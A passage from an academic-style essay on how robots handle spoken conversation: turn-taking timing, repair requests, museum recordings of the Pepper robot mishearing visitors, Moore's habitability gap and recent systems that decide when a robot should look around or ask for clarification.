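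When words do control what a robot does, the evidence for understanding is weaker, because a robot can produce the right movement in many ways. π0 used the words when it scored 98.2% on spatial relations, but it scored zero after the objects swapped places, which showed that it had not learned what "left of" means. If a robot coped with both new layouts and new combinations of words, its success would be much harder to explain without assuming that it knew what the words meant. We would have good reason to think that it had connected the separate words to objects, properties and relations, which is much of what a semantics-first theory requires.

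Such a robot might still only be labelling things, in Brandom's sense. It could pick out the milk under any description without grasping that milk can spill or go sour. It might treat "Could you pass the milk?" as a trigger for a movement without recognising that someone wants the milk. These experiments couldn't detect whether it recognised this, because nobody in them wanted the milk, and a robot told to fetch mustard that wasn't there could only move or stay still.

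## Recordings of conversation between people and with robots

In those tests, researchers typed each instruction and the robot received it whole. A person in a kitchen is more likely to say "Could you get me the, uh, no, the other one" while pointing, with the tap running, and to expect an immediate answer. Recordings of ordinary conversation show how people handle these difficulties, and recordings of people talking with robots show what happens when the robot can't.

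### What speech adds to the words

People speak with false starts, repetitions, laughter and fillers that gain them time, as Kennington (2021) points out in *The State of SLIVAR*. Their voices also carry information that a transcript leaves out. Marge and colleagues give the example of "oops", which can mean a small, harmless slip or a surprise that ruins the plan. Sometimes a listener can tell which only from the prosody, meaning the pitch, loudness and rhythm of the voice.

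A robot has to match gestures to words. When people say "put that there", some point while saying "there" and others just afterwards. The robot's camera and speech recogniser also take different amounts of time to process their input. The robot therefore has to keep track of when each gesture and word occurred, not just when its programs reported them.

Noise is a bigger problem for a robot than for a phone because the robot makes much of it. Its microphones pick up its own motors and voice as well as background sounds such as a running tap. *Talking with Robots* (Moore, 2019) mentions a well-known robot whose microphones are right next to its cooling fan. A robot can't stop listening while it moves, because that is when someone may need to say "stop". Marge and colleagues suggest using the situation to help interpret unclear speech. If a robot has just started moving, "stop", "wait" and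 "no" become more likely and "explain" less likely, and a recogniser could take this into account.

### How quickly people answer

Tanya Stivers and colleagues compared the timing of conversation in ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009). They measured the time from the end of each yes-or-no question to the start of the answer in video recordings of everyday talk. The average was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and ranged by language from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. People answered faster when they were confirming something and when the questioner was looking at them.

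*The intersection of turn-taking and repair* cites a comparison in Dutch that found no significant difference between the gaps before answers to questions and those in a random sample of turns, which suggests that answers are not unusually quick. *Human turn-taking development* describes a more recent study of 24 languages that found an average gap of only 59 milliseconds. The average therefore depends on the recordings, but both figures are too short for people to wait for silence and then think of a reply.

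Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, show this with a calculation:

1. A listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, because some consonants contain silences nearly that long.
2. Choosing between two replies that are already prepared takes about another 350.
3. Someone who waited for silence would therefore start speaking after about 550 milliseconds at the earliest, even with both replies ready.
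4. In the recordings they discuss, people start within 500 milliseconds 70–82% of the time.

Preparing a single word from scratch takes at least 600 milliseconds, so listeners must usually be working out their answer and predicting how the speaker's sentence will end while the speaker is still talking.

A delay can also change what an answer seems to mean. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome replies. In one recorded telephone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears nothing for two seconds and answers his own question, "Probably not." A robot that spends two seconds processing "Could you bring me the other mug?" may seem reluctant to fetch it.

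Silence is also a poor sign that someone has finished speaking. Levinson and Torreira report that the pause before the same speaker continues is on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the gap before another speaker starts. A robot that replies after a short silence will interrupt people, and one that waits longer will seem slow. *Requirements for a Social Robot as an Information Provider* (2024) reports that Pepper, a humanoid robot, sometimes began interpreting a sentence when the speaker had only paused, and that people quickly grew impatient when it took too long to respond.

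### Asking what someone meant

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, counted how often people ask one another to fix a misunderstanding. They filmed friends and families talking informally in 12 languages from five continents, one of them Argentine Sign Language. To avoid relying on a few talkative people, they took ten-minute segments from as many conversations as possible. In 48.5 hours they found 2,053 requests for repair, or one every 1.4 minutes. All 12 languages had the same three main types:

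| Type of request | Example from the study | What it might be in the kitchen | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry?" | Repeats the remark |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Which mug?" | Repeats or clarifies one part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "The blue one?" | "Yeah" |

People tended to make the most specific request they could. They used an open request 39% of the time in ordinary conditions and 78% of the time when noise had covered the remark. When an open request didn't solve the problem, only 17% of the next requests were open. "Huh?" is the easiest thing to say, but it leaves most of the work to the other person, so Dingemanse and colleagues see the preference for specific requests as a form of cooperation.

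A specific question also shows which level of Clark's ladder the listener has reached. If a robot can say only "I didn't understand", the woman can't tell whether it missed a word or can't see the mug.

The count covers only misunderstandings that a listener noticed and asked about. It leaves out cases where, for example, a listener confidently brings the wrong mug and the speaker has to find the mistake.

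### When Pepper misheard

In July 2022, Damien Rudaz and Christian Licoppe recorded 200 encounters between visitors and a Pepper robot at a science museum in Paris. Half took place in the entrance hall and half in a laboratory open to the public. Pepper ran a chatbot that could talk about many subjects. Once Pepper had detected no speech for a fifth of a second, its tablet displayed the words the robot had recognised.

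*Public speech recognition transcripts as a configuring parameter in human-agents interactions* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) describes a man who asks the robot Pepper, "What is your job?" Nearly two seconds later, Pepper's tablet shows "what is your mel". Pepper has only said "I heard" when the man throws back his head and walks away. A woman with him asks the question again, with longer pauses between the words. When the tablet shows the new transcript, she points at it and laughs, and talks to the man while Pepper is still answering.

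In another encounter, Pepper mistakes a woman's "look up" for "clean up" and replies that it doesn't have this feature. She accepts this as an answer to her request until her companion reads the tablet and tells her that she wasn't speaking loudly enough. She then repeats her question, stressing the word that Pepper got wrong.

Both times, the people made the repair by noticing the mistake, working out its cause and changing how they spoke. Pepper had supplied the clue, but its software couldn't interpret their reactions to it. To understand the man when he read "mel" aloud, a listener had to know what was on the tablet, and Pepper's chatbot didn't take that into account.

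People don't always know that a repair is needed. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compared three versions of a robot, all of which sometimes failed to hear people. Users of the baseline version looked confused and waited for it to react, while other users tried to fix the problem. Some people stop trying to have a conversation. In *Using the power of memes* (2023), a group of autistic children who had had several misunderstandings with Pepper began asking it nonsense questions to get funny answers or see what would make it malfunction.

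A robot could do more of the repair itself if it could tell that something had gone wrong. For *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025), researchers filmed 40 people in six conversations each with Furhat, a talking-head robot. Furhat followed scripts in which it interrupted, said too much or too little, or made irrelevant comments. After each exchange, people pressed a button to say whether it had made a mistake. The researchers could then check a program's judgements against these answers. Furhat also tried to repair its mistakes, but people often found these attempts unnatural, especially when they broke the flow of the conversation.

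### The habitability gap

Roger Moore, who studies speech technology at the University of Sheffield, thinks such difficulties have a deeper cause. His 2016 paper, *Is Spoken Language All-or-Nothing?*, cites a survey in which 13% of people used a voice assistant such as Siri every day and 46% had tried one once and given up. He explains this with a curve that Mike Phillips drew in 2006. A system with a few fixed commands is limited, but people know what to say to it. It becomes easier to use as it accepts more ways of speaking, until people can no longer tell what it will accept. Usability then falls sharply, a drop called the habitability gap.

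Part of Moore's remedy is to avoid misleading people. If a robot sounds human, they will expect it to understand like a human, so he recommends matching its voice, looks and behaviour to its weakest ability. For example, a robot with a poor grasp of language should have a robotic voice.

He then asks whether any robot with less than full language could hold a conversation, or whether "half a language" is impossible. His argument that it may be impossible goes roughly like this:

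1. People don't just decode words. Each works out what the other intends, and expects the other to do the same.
2. They can do this because they have similar bodies, experiences and minds, so each can use their own abilities as a guide to the other's.
3. A robot lacks this similarity and has no comparable model of other minds.
4. The mutual understanding that conversation depends on therefore can't arise, however good the robot's speech recognition is.

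Moore suggests that a general-purpose talking robot might be as impossible as a faster-than-light vehicle. But he points out that mismatched partners do talk successfully, such as adults with small children, native speakers with foreigners, and owners with dogs.

These exceptions weaken the argument more than Moore allows. Three-year-olds converse well although, as Sterelny argues, they probably can't keep track of intentions about intentions. So half a language seems possible, as long as the other person makes up for what is missing. The third step has also become harder to defend since 2016, because language models can now often generate a likely account of what someone wanted and why. People disagree about whether this amounts to a model of a mind.

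The habitability gap has changed but not gone away. People can now talk about almost anything with a robot that has a modern language model, but they still can't tell from its conversation what its arm can do. If a robot talks fluently about soufflés, people may ask it to make one, and some of the networks that control robot arms start moving the arm even when the instruction is impossible to carry out.

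Moore is more hopeful in his 2019 paper. He says that robots need to understand as well as speak and listen, and that talking with a robot is necessarily situated and grounded, so working on it may reveal more about pragmatics. He takes this to support the "pragmatics-first" view, a phrase he cites from Bar-On, who uses it about how language evolved.

The museum recordings partly support Moore's expectation. Pepper's trouble began when it misheard words, but what people did next depended on whose turn it was, what everyone could see and what they thought Pepper was doing. Typing questions to the same chatbot would have taught a researcher little about this. A semanticist can agree that robots are a good way to study pragmatics and still hold that "look up" had its meaning before the woman said it to Pepper.

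### What researchers wanted in 2020

Moore also took part in the workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in October 2019. The resulting report, by Marge and colleagues, gives the best overall picture of what the field thought it lacked. Most robots at the time used a chain of programs. One turned speech into text, another chose a response and a third read it aloud, and each waited for the one before it to finish. The report's 31 recommendations include the following:

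- Every component should process speech as it arrives and not wait for the end of a turn.
- Recognisers should cope with moving robots and several speakers. The report proposes recording about a thousand hours of people talking to robots in different places.
- Robots should make use of prosody, both to understand people and to express uncertainty or urgency.
- Robots should work with groups, which requires them to know when someone is talking to them.
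- Researchers should find more ways for robots to recover from misunderstandings about their surroundings, including raising an eyebrow or slowing down to signal doubt before saying anything.

Marge and colleagues argued that assistants such as Siri had avoided real interaction by steering people toward exchanges of one command and one response. They also doubted that a robot's whole system would ever be trained as a single network, because there would never be enough data for all the tasks. Vision-language-action models have since combined seeing, reading and moving in a single network, though in designs such as Gemini Robotics a separate model handles conversation.

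At a second workshop in 2023, researchers discussed language models. *Dialogue with Robots* (Kennington, Alikhani and colleagues, 2024) reports the concern that a model trained only on text can chat about mugs in general but can't refer to the one on the table. Models that also take in images have largely removed that obstacle. The report also proposes a test in which a person and a robot must work together on something urgent enough to make them interrupt, ask for clarification and explain their decisions, none of which the instruction tests on robot arms required.

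Speech-to-speech models, which companies began to offer in 2024, replace the chain of programs with a network that takes in sound and produces sound. They don't have to discard tone and hesitation at the first step, and some can listen while they talk. This removes a major cause of slow, flat exchanges. A robot in a museum hall still has to separate one voice from the crowd and work out whether a question was meant for it.

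Information about tone may also fail to reach the network that controls the robot's movement. When a reasoning model sends that network written instructions, anything the model detects in a voice is lost unless the instructions convey it. If the woman says "the *glass* one" nervously, the model has to write something like "grip it gently".

### Looking around or asking

A robot that doesn't know which object someone means can look for more information or ask. Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, built a system called CLUE that looks. They ran it on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in places it had no map of. Asked to find the barrel with the hazardous contents, Spot had to find out where the barrels were and what made one hazardous. It worked as follows:

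1. A language model listed what it knew, what it was guessing and what it still needed to find out.
2. It chose something to look for, such as "barrel", and the system compared this with every point on a map that the robot was building from its camera images.
3. The robot went to a likely place and a vision-language model answered a specific question about what was there.
4. The language model revised its list and chose the next step. When tarpaulins covered two of the barrels, the robot pulled them off and read the signs underneath.

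For the comparison in the second step, let s be how similar a point on the map is to "barrel", and let each s_b be how similar it is to a background word such as "object", "ground" or "wall". The system's confidence that the point belongs to a barrel is

κ = e^s / (e^s + Σ e^(s_b))

Suppose a point scores 0.8 for "barrel" and 0.2 for each of the three background words. Its confidence is 2.23 / (2.23 + 3.66), or 0.38. A point on a wall that scores 0.1 for "barrel", 0.8 for "wall" and 0.2 for each of the other two background words has a confidence of only 0.19. The system keeps the points above a threshold and groups them into places worth visiting. If a search for "red backpack" finds nothing, the language model can try "backpack" or "bag".

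Ravichandran and colleagues gave the robot 15 tasks and ran each once:

| System | Specific object (6 tasks) | Object for a purpose (6 tasks) | Hidden object (3 tasks) | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given step-by-step instructions | | | | 14 |
| CLUE | 5 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| Same map, but no checking | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The system without checking usually went to the first likely object and stopped, even if it was the wrong one. The large difference between 13 and 3 is good evidence that checking helps, but 13 and 14 differ by a single task, which is too little to judge how close CLUE comes to a robot that has been told what to do.

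When someone said "I need something to carry my robot outside", CLUE suggested a packing box rather than a cart. A person might have asked whether a box would do, but CLUE couldn't, because its six possible actions were going somewhere, inspecting, grasping, placing, searching the map and giving a final answer. The researchers had assumed that the robot could find whatever it needed by looking. This works for a barrel with a sign on it, but looking won't reveal which of two identical mugs someone has in mind.

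Other researchers have worked on when a robot should ask for clarification. *CLUE* (Abrini and Chetouani, 2026) presents a different system with the same name, which uses the attention that a vision-language model gives to each part of an image while processing an instruction. If the image shows two apples, "the apple" produces a peak of attention on both, while "the red apple" produces a peak on only one. A small network learns to recognise ambiguous instructions from these patterns.

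Abrini and Chetouani tested this on 100 real photographs, each with one ambiguous and one clear instruction. The network was right 73% of the time. A version of the vision-language model trained to answer "yes" or "no" was right 83% of the time. Two general models without this training did no better than chance, and one classified every instruction as ambiguous.

A model can learn to ask questions for the wrong reason. In a widely used collection of dialogues, every conversation includes at least one question, so a model trained on it always asks, even when the request is clear. Similarly, robot arms trained with only one object on the table learned to pick up whatever was there. A well-phrased question is therefore weak evidence of understanding unless the robot also doesn't ask when the request is clear.

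Several systems try to ask questions only when necessary. In *Take That for Me* (2025), a robot receives requests such as "take that" for things it can't currently see. It first tries to identify the object and asks a question only if it fails. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a model scores each action the robot could take from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the instruction. If several remain possible, the robot asks one short question that presents the options, much like the restricted requests in human conversation. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to overestimate how well they have understood vague commands, and that asking questions brought the results closer to what users wanted. Its experiments produced images, and the system has not yet been tried on a working robot.

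### When people make the robot's replies fit

*Playing the Robot's Advocate* (Rudaz and Licoppe, 2025) describes how bystanders at the Paris museum made sense of Pepper's silences and odd replies. A man asks Pepper for a joke, and it says nothing. Two people behind him explain that it hasn't finished its dance and that he is disturbing it. Pepper then tells him to say "Stop dancing" if he wants it to stop. He does, and Pepper replies that it can't, because it isn't dancing. Everyone laughs, and one of the bystanders says that Pepper is trolling the man. They interpret the contradiction as a joke, which would require Pepper to have a sharp sense of what the man expected.

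In another recording, Pepper explains where its name comes from and a girl laughs. Pepper says, "Pardon?", as it is programmed to do whenever it hears a sound without recognisable words. The girl protests that she didn't say anything. Two people with her tell her that Pepper has introduced itself and she should do the same, so she says, "My name is Emilie." The exchange ends as a polite introduction, although Pepper's program had not started one.

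Rudaz and Licoppe conclude that the people around Pepper partly produced its social ability. People also help each other's remarks make sense, so this is hard to distinguish from what happens in human conversation. Conversation analysts usually judge understanding by what someone does next, so they count an exchange as successful if everyone can carry on. Visitors who could read Pepper's tablet instead judged the robot by whether it had heard the right words.

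The two standards gave different results for the woman who said "look up". If the tablet had been blank, the recording would have shown a request, a polite refusal and no sign that Pepper had misheard her.
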